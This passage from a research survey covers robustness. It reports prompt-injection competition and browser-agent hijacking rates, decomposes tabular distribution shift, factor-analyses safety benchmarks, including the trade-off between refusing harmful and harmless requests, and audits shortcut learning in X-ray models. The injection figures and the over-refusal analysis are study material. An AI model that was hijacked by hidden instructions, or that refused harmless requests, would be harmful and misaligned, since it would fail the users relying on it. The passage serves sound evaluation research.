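Developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so tests of these models can compare robustness with capability but not with size. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 frontier models by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads. About 3% of the 272,000 attempts succeeded. Capability and robustness were only weakly correlated, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and highly vulnerable.

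Within one company's models, the trend can look much stronger. VentureBeat compared figures on browser agents from Anthropic's May 2026 safety report. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, attempts to hijack the agent succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Claude Mythos Preview. These models differ in more than size, so the figures don't show what caused the improvement. With extra safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5% with reasoning on and to zero with it off, so reasoning had no visible benefit there.

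Progress also varied between tests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 in multi-turn safety tests, but better on questions about elections.

### Audio and tables

These scaling studies cover images and text, so they can't show whether larger models fail less in every modality. The nearest evidence for audio comes from the smallest Whisper model, whose varied training data seemed to make up for its size on unfamiliar recordings, but this doesn't show how the compute needed to attack a speech recogniser changes with the recogniser's size. A comparable study would adversarially train several sizes of one recogniser on the same recordings and measure how much compute the attacker and defender each use. If the hypothesis of McDonald and colleagues is right, reasoning should help more against harmful requests in ordinary speech than against recordings with calculated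 distortions.

Tables need a different experiment because TabPFN and TabICL have no written reasoning to lengthen. Their closest equivalent is a larger context, since more labelled rows give the model more to compute with when it makes a prediction. Djilani and colleagues tested adversarial rows in the context but didn't compare several sizes of the same model. To separate the kinds of scale, researchers would have to vary the number of parameters, pretraining tables and adversarial rows one at a time.

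## Surveys of distribution shift across kinds of data

Varied training data made CLIP and Whisper more robust to unfamiliar photos and recordings. It might do the same for a model for tabular data, depending on how the data in use differs from the training data.

### Changed inputs and changed answers

A dataset pairs inputs, X, with answers, Y. In an X-shift, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps the same answer or the same odds of each answer. In a Y|X-shift (read "Y given X"), the answers to the same inputs change. Most real shifts combine the two.

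In an invented example, a lender trains a model in town A, where every applicant has a salaried job and 90% repay. The model predicts repayment for everyone and is right 90% of the time. In town B, half the applicants are seasonal workers, who repay only 20% of the time in any town. The model's accuracy there is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55%. This is an X-shift. More varied training data would help, because examples of seasonal workers from any town would lead the model to predict default for them, raising its accuracy in town B to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85%.

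In town C, everyone is salaried, as in town A, but the main employer has just closed and only 30% repay. This Y|X-shift lowers the model's accuracy to 30%. Adding seasonal workers to the training data wouldn't help, because the data already includes many applicants with the same features as those in town C, and most of them repaid. No single rule for salaried applicants suits both towns. Predicting repayment is right 90% of the time in A and 30% in C, while predicting default is right 10% of the time in A and 70% in C. With a new column for whether the main employer has closed, and examples from towns where it has, a model could reach 90% in A and 70% in C.

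Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, showed how to divide a loss of accuracy between the two kinds of shift. Let P be the training data, Q the new data, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the model's average error on input *x* in each. The method compares these errors on S, a mix of the inputs that are common in both:

increase in error = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

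The middle term measures the Y|X-shift, because it keeps the inputs fixed and changes the answers. The outer terms measure the X-shift, because they change only the inputs. Towns A and B share only salaried applicants, and the model's error on them is 10% in both towns, so the middle term is zero and the whole 35-point loss is X-shift. Between A and C, the error on salaried applicants rises from 10% to 70%, so the whole 60-point loss is Y|X-shift.

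Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data by predicting who had a job. A model trained on West Virginia data without the education column was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed much of the loss to a Y|X-shift, and restoring the column raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. When they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under, the method detected an X-shift. Adding people of all ages to the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%.

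### Images and text

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested how well a model's accuracy on ordinary images predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. They trained over 3,000 models, varying the architecture, settings, amount of data and length of training. They plotted each model's accuracy on both kinds of images, scaling both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. This transform works much like the logit scale used for effective robustness.

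On most of the shifts, models fell almost exactly on a line when their accuracy on the shifted data was plotted against their ordinary accuracy. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 models tested on photos with artificial fog, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite photos from later years. Random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and deep networks trained on the same data followed the same line. Training longer or on more data of the same sort moved a model along the line but not off it. On these shifts, knowing a model's training method would therefore add little to a prediction based on its ordinary accuracy.

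Pretraining on other data sometimes changed the linear relationship between models' accuracy on the original test data and their accuracy on shifted data. Models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as models without pretraining for CIFAR-10 and satellite photos, but a different line for photos from wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues conjectured that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with new camera positions, whereas satellite photos are all taken from above.

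Two other shifts broke the pattern. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. With random noise added to CIFAR-10 photos, R² was only 0.44, but it rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the photos.

Miller and colleagues also proved that a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose that two classes of data are scattered around opposite centres. A shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the scatter by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

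Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, models with accuracies of 80% and 90% on ordinary data will score about 72% and 82% on the shifted data. The proof's margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs so, other things being equal, it is about 12 times as wide for a table with 20 columns as for a CIFAR-10 photo with 3,072 values. This is a reason to expect less regular results for tables even if no important column is missing, although real tables may not resemble this simple case.

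Text models' scores on new test sets also followed lines when plotted against their scores on the original test. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested over 100 models that were trained on Wikipedia articles and answer questions by picking out words from a passage. They wrote new test sets using the original procedure but took the passages from other sources. They scored the models by F1, which measures how well the chosen words match the correct answer.

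| Source of passages | Average loss, models | Average loss, people | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 3.8 points | 0.1 points | 0.97 |
| Reddit posts | 14.0 points | 2.9 points | 0.90 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 points | 3.0 points | 0.89 |

People did nearly as well on the new passages, so the passages still contained what was needed to answer the questions. The drop in the models' scores is therefore probably mostly due to X-shift, though the study did not measure how much each kind of shift contributed.

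These benchmarks can't show which modality suffers most from distribution shift, because researchers choose the shifts. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets of images, text, code and molecules for *WILDS*, and included only shifts that caused large drops in performance. They left out real shifts that did little harm, such as those between driving scenes in different locations and between Yelp reviews by different users. They also wanted shifts that better training could plausibly overcome, which may have excluded some Y|X-shifts caused by missing information, since training often can't overcome those.

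Koh and colleagues also warned that a drop in performance can reflect a harder test instead of a shift. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed wheat heads are harder to detect even for a model trained on photos from those regions. So wherever they could, they compared two models on the same shifted test set, one trained with some data from the new source and one without.

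None of these surveys covers speech, but Whisper and the recogniser trained only on read speech would not fall on one line, because they performed equally well on read speech and not elsewhere. A recording usually contains nearly everything needed to transcribe it, so new accents and background noise are mostly X-shifts. This is consistent with the benefit Whisper seemed to get from varied data. Speech can also have Y|X-shifts, such as when one collection of transcripts includes every "um" and another omits them, so that the same recording has two correct transcripts.

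### Tables

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health, finance and education. The accuracy of a well-tuned tree-based model fell by as little as 1.3 points, for predicting incomes in a new region, and as much as 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at new schools would answer their next question correctly.

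Ordinary and shifted accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. That is an R² of about 0.66, well below most of the image results. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because Miller, Taori and colleagues fitted a separate line for each shift, while Gardner and colleagues pooled all 15 tasks. Pooling can produce a correlation by itself, since a task that is easy on ordinary data is often easy on shifted data too. The 0.81 therefore doesn't show that a model that beats another on ordinary data for a given task will also beat it on shifted data.

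No method consistently beat the tree-based baselines (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost). Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data mainly by lowering the former. These results are a reason to doubt that the training paradigm explains much of the accuracy lost under shift, at least among the paradigms tested.

Accuracy fell more when the frequency of the two answers changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relationship between the drop in accuracy and the size of either the X-shift or the Y|X-shift. The correlation doesn't identify the cause of the drop, because either kind of shift can change the answer frequency. In the lending example, the share of applicants who repay falls from 90% in town A to 55% in town B because of an X-shift, and to 30% in town C because of a Y|X-shift.

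Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, divided up the losses with the method of Cai and colleagues. They examined 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, using census and traffic data. Y|X-shift accounted for most of the loss in over 80% of the pairs (the paper gives both 80% and 87.2%). They also trained models with 22 methods and many different settings, and fitted a line for each of seven shifts:

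| Prediction | Shift | Accuracy lost | Share due to Y\|X-shift | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% | 0.37 |
| Length of taxi ride | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severity of road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% | 0.04 |
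| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% | 0.84 |

The two shifts that were mostly X-shift had the best-fitting lines, so ordinary accuracy can predict shifted accuracy fairly well in tabular data too. The number of columns can't explain the differences in fit, because the same nine-column income data gave an R² of 0.84 between age groups and 0.19 between California and Puerto Rico. However, the researchers created the age shift by sampling people of different ages, and seven shifts are too few to establish a rule. Among the five shifts dominated by Y|X-shift, a larger share of Y|X-shift didn't mean a worse fit.

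Y|X-shift isn't a constant feature of tables either. Liu and colleagues also looked at five popular tabular benchmarks, training a model on the largest demographic group and testing it on the smallest. For each, they calculated

relative regret = (error of the model from the old group ÷ lowest error achievable on the new group) − 1.

If a model is wrong 30% of the time and the best possible model is wrong 20% of the time, the first model has a relative regret of 50%. Relative regret was small on all five benchmarks, which suggests that the relation between inputs and answers was much the same in both groups.

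Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a larger version of the study that was last revised in 2025. They tested 45 methods on eight datasets and again found that Y|X-shifts were the most common. Robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and choices such as the type of underlying model mattered more than how the robust methods defined the shifts they guarded against.

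### The same tables written as text

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines 7,650 shifts between US states, with 2,550 ordered pairs of states for each of three prediction tasks. The losses came mainly from Y|X-shift. This strengthens the finding for American census data but provides little evidence about tables in general, because Liu and colleagues' study also used all three tasks.

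Zeng and colleagues also changed the form of the data by writing out each row as text, in phrases such as "The [feature name] is [value]". A language model converted the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, and a small neural network used it to make the prediction. They compared this approach with methods that used the original columns, counting only shifts on which the best method led by more than one percentage point. The embedding approach did best on 85% of these shifts when the task was predicting income, 78% for moving house and 45% for public health insurance.

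After further training on 32 labelled rows from the new state, the figures were 86%, 86% and 56%. The extra rows helped most where the Y|X-shift was strongest. For public health insurance, they raised the score by 5.4 points on the 500 worst shifts, compared with an average of 1.2 points across all 2,550.

Zeng and colleagues suggest that a language model's general knowledge may make up for missing variables. Embeddings alone can do this only to a limited extent. Two people with identical rows in different states get identical embeddings, so the embeddings can't distinguish them if their answers differ. Embeddings may help the network learn better patterns from the columns it has, but only information about the new state can show how the answers differ there. The 32 labelled rows provide some of that information. Zeng and colleagues also tried adding a description of each state's economy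 from Wikipedia, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Hidden causes and gradual drift

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, explain how one unrecorded cause can produce several shifts at once. They consider a hidden confounder, *U*, a variable that affects both the inputs and the answer but isn't in the data. The relation that a model learns is then an average over the values of *U*:

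P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, u) × P(u|X), summed over all values *u*.

In the lending example, *U* is whether the main employer has closed. Suppose a model is trained on many towns where the employer is still open, and 90% of salaried applicants there repay. If half the salaried applicants instead live in towns where the employer has closed, and only 30% of salaried applicants in those towns repay, the combined rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%, even though the rate within each kind of town is unchanged. Closures also reduce repayment overall, which changes the frequency of the answers, and may push people into seasonal work, which changes the inputs. Because a hidden cause can produce both Y|X-shift and a change in answer frequency, it may explain why TableShift's losses tracked answer frequency while Liu and colleagues traced theirs to Y|X-shift.

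Reddy and colleagues proved that when a hidden confounder shifts, predicting well requires learning relations specific to each environment as well as those that hold everywhere. Columns that carry information about the confounder can help even if they don't affect the answer. For example, the number of closed shops in a town doesn't make anyone default on a loan, but it may indicate that the local employer has closed. This fits an earlier result they cite, that across 16 tabular datasets, models that used every available column did better on both ordinary and shifted data than models that used only the likely causes of the answer.

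A model may be able to anticipate gradual changes in the relation between inputs and answers. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) pretrained a version of the tabular foundation model TabPFN on synthetic tables in which the strength of the causal links changed over time. Each row in the context has a time label, so the model can look for a trend and extend it. On 18 small datasets, ten of them real, its accuracy on later data was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest baselines. The baselines included ordinary TabPFN, XGBoost and CatBoost.

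Training can therefore reduce losses from Y|X-shift in tables, at least when the developers' assumptions about the change are right. For example, developers can use past rows to find that repayment has fallen by two points a year, but not to predict that an employer will close next month.

### Modality or missing information

Liu and colleagues conjectured that Y|X-shifts are common in tables because tables leave out relevant variables, while a photo or a passage usually contains most of the information needed to find the answer. If they are right, modality is at most an indirect cause of these shifts. Adding the missing variable to a table should then remove the shift, and images and text that lack important information should also have Y|X-shifts.

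The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. Liu and colleagues noticed that the shift in incomes between California and Puerto Rico was strongest for college-educated people in fields such as business and education. They guessed that language mattered and added a column for English proficiency, which reduced XGBoost's loss of accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. But the same column didn't help significantly when they applied Californian models to South Dakota. Some other variable may be missing there, but that explanation is too easy, because almost any Y|X-shift can be blamed on an unnamed variable. The Puerto Rico result is more convincing because Liu and colleagues named the variable before they tested it.

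There is less evidence on images and text. One task in WILDS is to predict a region's wealth from satellite photos of countries that were not in the training data. Two neighbourhoods may look alike from above but differ in wealth because of something the photo doesn't show. Another task is to predict star ratings from the text of reviews by new users. One reviewer in the dataset complained that the colour of some shoes faded very quickly and still gave them five stars. A less generous reviewer might write the same words and give three. Both tasks plausibly involve Y|X-shifts, but WILDS does not measure how much of the loss in performance those shifts caused.

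Cai and colleagues divided up the loss for one image task, classifying land use in satellite photos, and found that the split depended on the training method. They compared the features a network computed from each photo instead of the raw pixels. With ordinary training, most of the loss came from a change in the mix of features. They then trained the network to make old and new photos hard to tell apart by their features. This reduced the loss from the changed mix but increased the loss from a changed relation between features and answers, and the network was no more accurate on new photos than before. A network can thus create a missing-variable problem by discarding information that was in the photo.

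*Accuracy on the Line* found that ordinary accuracy did not predict shifted accuracy on tumour slides from different hospitals, even though the hospitals' different staining and imaging methods mainly change the inputs. A poor fit to the line therefore does not prove a Y|X-shift, and an irregular result need not come from a missing variable.

Missing information explains more of these results than modality does, because it can account for differences among tables as well as between tables and photos. The two are still related in practice, because someone has to choose a table's columns in advance, whereas a camera also records things nobody thought to ask about. A direct test would be to predict the same outcome from different kinds of data, such as household wealth from survey tables and from satellite photos of the same places, and measure how much of each model's performance loss between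 the same two countries comes from Y|X-shift. If missing information is the cause, Y|X-shift should shrink in both modalities as researchers add the relevant variables, and an uninformative photo should do no better than an equally uninformative table.

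## Whether safety scores rise and fall together

Researchers can also give many models a range of safety tests and see which scores rise and fall together. If models that resist jailbreaks also tend to give truthful answers, vulnerability to jailbreaks and untruthfulness may have a common cause. This method uses each model's overall scores, whereas error consistency compares mistakes on individual inputs.

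### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis looks for a few unmeasured traits, called factors, that could produce the correlations among many scores. In the simplest version, one factor *F* influences every test. A model's score on test *i*, rescaled so that scores average 0 and have a variance of 1, is

zᵢ = λᵢF + eᵢ,

where the loading λᵢ is the strength of the test's link to the factor and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. The correlation between tests *i* and *j* should then be λᵢλⱼ. Three tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for example, should have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. The factor explains the average of the squared loadings, here (0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49)/3, or 65% of the variance. If the real correlations don't fit this pattern, researchers add more factors.

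A factor summarises differences between the models tested but doesn't identify their cause. A single factor could reflect model size, the amount of safety training or general ability. A failure that affects every model equally won't show up in the analysis, because it creates no differences between them.

### Three factors in eight text benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 language models on eight text benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark with a formula from educational testing. A model with ability θ passes a question with probability

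1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. If *a* is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 88% of the time.

The factor analysis covered the 134 models with a valid score on every question. One factor explained 47% of the variance in their abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three:

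| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but almost none with truthfulness (0.01), so a model that reliably refuses harmful requests isn't necessarily more truthful.

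OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Differences in how readily models refuse would explain this. Suppose a model rates how dangerous each request looks and refuses anything above a threshold, with harmful requests spread evenly from 6 to 10 and harmless lookalikes from 4 to 8. With a threshold of 7, it refuses 75% of the harmful requests and 25% of the harmless ones. With a threshold of 5, it refuses all the harmful requests and 75% of the harmless ones. A model that was better at telling the two apart could score higher on both kinds of test, so the negative correlations suggest that the models differed more in their thresholds than in this ability.

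The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was −0.18, but it rose to 0.78 when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard scores. Averaging OR-Bench-Hard with the other two therefore hides what each kind of test measures.

The third factor is less certain than the first two. Some statistical criteria favoured two factors and others favoured three, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" as a robust conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks that score responses by simple text matching, so the scoring method may be part of what they share. The factor names may also mislead, because five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests but only three belong to the refusal factor. Do-Not-Answer, one of the other two, is grouped with TruthfulQA.

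### Benchmarks with the same label

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, examined whether benchmarks with the same label agree. They adapted two ideas from the social sciences, convergent validity (tests of the same concept agree) and discriminant validity (tests of different concepts agree less). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped four that barely separated the models and four whose results depended too much on how models formatted their answers, leaving 48 for analysis.

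Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, ranked the models in similar orders. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the two labels may not refer to separate abilities. By contrast, many correlations between safety benchmarks with the same label, whether refusal, bias or recognising unsafe content, were near zero or negative. These benchmarks may still be valid, because a label such as "bias" may cover several largely unrelated behaviours.

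Desai and colleagues also found that refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) needed separate traits to predict models' answers more than any other pair of concepts did. This result and the single refusal factor above are probably due to the same trade-off, although they seem to contradict each other. Desai and colleagues' shared-trait model assumes that a higher level of the trait helps on both benchmarks, so it can't represent a trait that helps on one and hurts on the other.

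Sharing a format sometimes predicted the correlation between two tests better than sharing a concept did. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.275 for a shared scoring format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation. Bias benchmarks had a similar pattern. A model's rank on gender questions was closer to its rank on race questions from the same benchmark than to its rank on gender questions from another.

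BBQ, a bias benchmark, can end up measuring reasoning ability rather than bias. Some of its questions describe ambiguous situations, where the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A biased model may choose a stereotype instead, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

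### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. These included R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions were unsafe, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will do harmful tasks. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge seemed less safe on AgentHarm (correlation −0.64). Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

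Wang and colleagues declined to infer a common factor. In an analysis of the models' ranks on these three benchmarks and two knowledge tests, the strongest component explained 41% of the variance. With 18 models and five scores, the strongest component in random data would explain more than about 44% one time in twenty, so 41% is weak evidence of a shared trait, even though it is close to the 47% for one factor in the larger study. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a similar check against random data, and three factors passed it in their main version.

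Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate jailbreak test after adjustment for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is evidence that they measure the same behaviour, but not that one trait underlies safety in general. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues resampled the models by developer.

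### Safety scores that follow capability

Two safety scores can rise together because both depend on general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by combining language models' results on 12 ordinary benchmarks into one capability score. About half of the safety benchmarks studied correlated strongly with this score. For chat models, the correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.82 for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which the paper calls safetywashing.

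Other failures got worse as capability rose. Capability had a correlation of −0.67 with resistance to sycophancy and between −0.28 and −0.43 with resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that, among models that produce both text and images, attacks also succeeded more often against the more capable ones. The correlation between capability and attack success was 0.96 for text output and 0.53 for image output.

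Capability can be removed from a comparison with a partial correlation. If two safety tests have a correlation *r* with each other, and correlations *s* and *t* with capability, the correlation that remains is

(r − st) / √((1 − s²)(1 − t²)).

If *s* and *t* are both 0.8 and *r* is 0.64, no correlation remains after controlling for capability. The factor analysis of the eight safety benchmarks included no separate measure of capability, so some of its factors may partly reflect capability.

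Ren and colleagues also compare text and images, which is rare. The figures below are correlations between capability and safety scores, which are arranged so that higher is better. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

| Test | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural examples selected because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Attacks calculated from a model's gradients | −0.28 | −0.42 |
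| Calibration, measured by the Brier score | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Calibration, measured by root mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The results depended far more on the kind of test than on the modality. The two calibration measures even suggest opposite conclusions about calibration, because the Brier score also improves with accuracy. However, the language and image columns come from different models, and the gradient attacks on images used only adversarially trained networks. The table therefore can't show whether a model that resists attacks on images also resists them in text.

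### Crossing failure type with modality

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced the multitrait-multimethod matrix in 1959 to separate the trait a test measures from the method it uses. Researchers measure several traits in the same people, each by several methods, such as depression and anxiety by both questionnaire and interview. If the tests work, scores on the depression questionnaire should correlate more strongly with scores from the depression interview than with scores on the anxiety questionnaire. Desai and colleagues drew on this design but couldn't apply it fully, because existing benchmarks don't systematically test each concept in each format.

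To study AI failures, the trait could be the type of failure and the method could be the modality. Researchers would take many models that accept both text and images and measure how well each one resists jailbreaks and shortcuts in both modalities. These are invented correlations:

| | Jailbreaks, text | Jailbreaks, images | Shortcuts, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, images | 0.70 | | |
| Shortcuts, text | 0.25 | 0.10 | |
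| Shortcuts, images | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Here, failures cluster by type. A model that resists jailbreaks in text tends to resist them in images (0.70), but its resistance to text jailbreaks is only weakly related to its use of shortcuts in text (0.25).

The correlations give the size of each effect if every score is the sum of a general trait, a trait for the failure type, a trait for the modality and noise, and if these components are independent and each has the same weight in every test. Tests that differ in both failure type and modality share only the general trait, so their correlation of 0.10 means that it accounts for 10% of the variance. Sharing a modality raises the correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, so modality accounts for 15%. Sharing a failure type raises it from 0.10 to 0.70, so failure type accounts for 60%. The remaining 15% is noise. If the 0.70s and 0.25s were swapped, failures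 would cluster by modality instead. If all six correlations were about 0.70, a general trait such as capability would be the most likely explanation.

The matrix doesn't include the training paradigm, which could still explain a modality effect. If only some developers train their models thoroughly on images, those models may do better on every image test. Researchers could check this by recalculating the correlations among models with similar training. If the modality effect disappeared, training would be the better explanation.

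Such a study would also need many models. Wang and colleagues calculated that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.62. A study of that size could probably detect the invented correlation of 0.70, but not the one of 0.25. For models that work on tables, the study would need a different pair of failures, such as adversarial examples and shortcuts, because jailbreaks don't apply to them.

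### Partial attempts

No published study appears to have filled in such a matrix. The factor analysis, the comparison of 56 benchmarks and the agent audit all relied on text, so they can't separate failure type from modality.

Some studies cover one type of failure in two modalities. *Towards Evaluating Proactive Risk Awareness of Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that models that noticed more risks in text also noticed more in images. Without a second type of failure to compare, this result can't show whether the correlation reflects a specific skill or just general ability. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) found that both the choice of model and the modality affected how often attacks succeeded. Text-only attacks were slightly more effective than attacks combining text and images, but the study tested only four models. The omni-model tests by Pan and colleagues likewise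 covered only one type of failure.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CSR-Bench*, came closest to a full crossing. They tested three failures (harmful answers, refusals of harmless requests and biased judgements) with images and text together, and then with text alone. For the text version, a language model rewrote each image and question as a single sentence with the same meaning. Of the 13 models compared, 12 had lower safety scores with images than with text alone, all 13 had lower scores for answering harmless requests, and 10 had worse bias scores.

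With images, the first two scores both fell in 12 of the 13 models, which suggests that the models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If images had only changed the models' refusal thresholds, one score should have risen as the other fell. Some of the differences are tiny, though, and at least one figure must be wrong, because it implies that LLaVA-1.5 answered more than 100% of the harmless requests in text.

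Liu and colleagues also describe a clear trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests for images, like the one in text. But across all 16 models tested with images, the correlation between the two is only about −0.3, and it changes to about +0.3 without the two Qwen3-VL models that answer without extended reasoning. The text result therefore may not carry over to images, and finding out would require testing more models. Liu and colleagues did not publish the correlations between failures across modalities that the matrix requires.

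A crossed study would also need image tests whose results depend on the images. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined a benchmark in which a model judges whether an instruction is safe in the pictured scene. When the wording differed between the safe and unsafe cases, 10 of 14 models separated them better from the text alone than from the text and image together. When the wording was identical and only the image could distinguish the cases, every model was close to chance. Scores on such a test could correlate strongly with scores on a text test because both measure how models respond to text.

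## Case audits of shortcuts

Benchmark scores can show that a model fails, but not which pattern in the data it relied on. To find the pattern, researchers audit a single model or a few models trained on the same data. Several of the audits below measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random person with the disease higher than one without it, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

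### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on both sets appeared to detect pneumonia very well, with an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources.

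Much of that score probably came from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's, so a model can do well by rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, ranking them by hospital alone is correct 73% of the time. Another 25% of the time, both come from the same hospital, and a guess is right half the time. That gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a baseline that ignored the images.

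They then trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. But cropping out the corner wouldn't have prevented this, because on average 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% confidence.

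None of this proves that the network used the hospital an image came from to help predict pneumonia. To test that, Zech and colleagues built training sets that each had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals. They tested each network on new images with the same split as its training set, and on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

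| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The networks performed better at the original hospitals as the hospital became a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but their performance in Indiana did not improve. It is less certain whether the shortcut made them worse there, because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images.

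The original network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where identifying the hospital can't improve predictions. On Indiana images it was 0.815, no worse than the AUCs of networks trained at a single hospital (0.756 and 0.725). The shortcut clearly inflated the test score, but it may not have harmed the network's performance elsewhere.

Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same problem in models for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays. The models were accurate on images from sources used in training but performed poorly on images from new sources.

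### Inference without the premise

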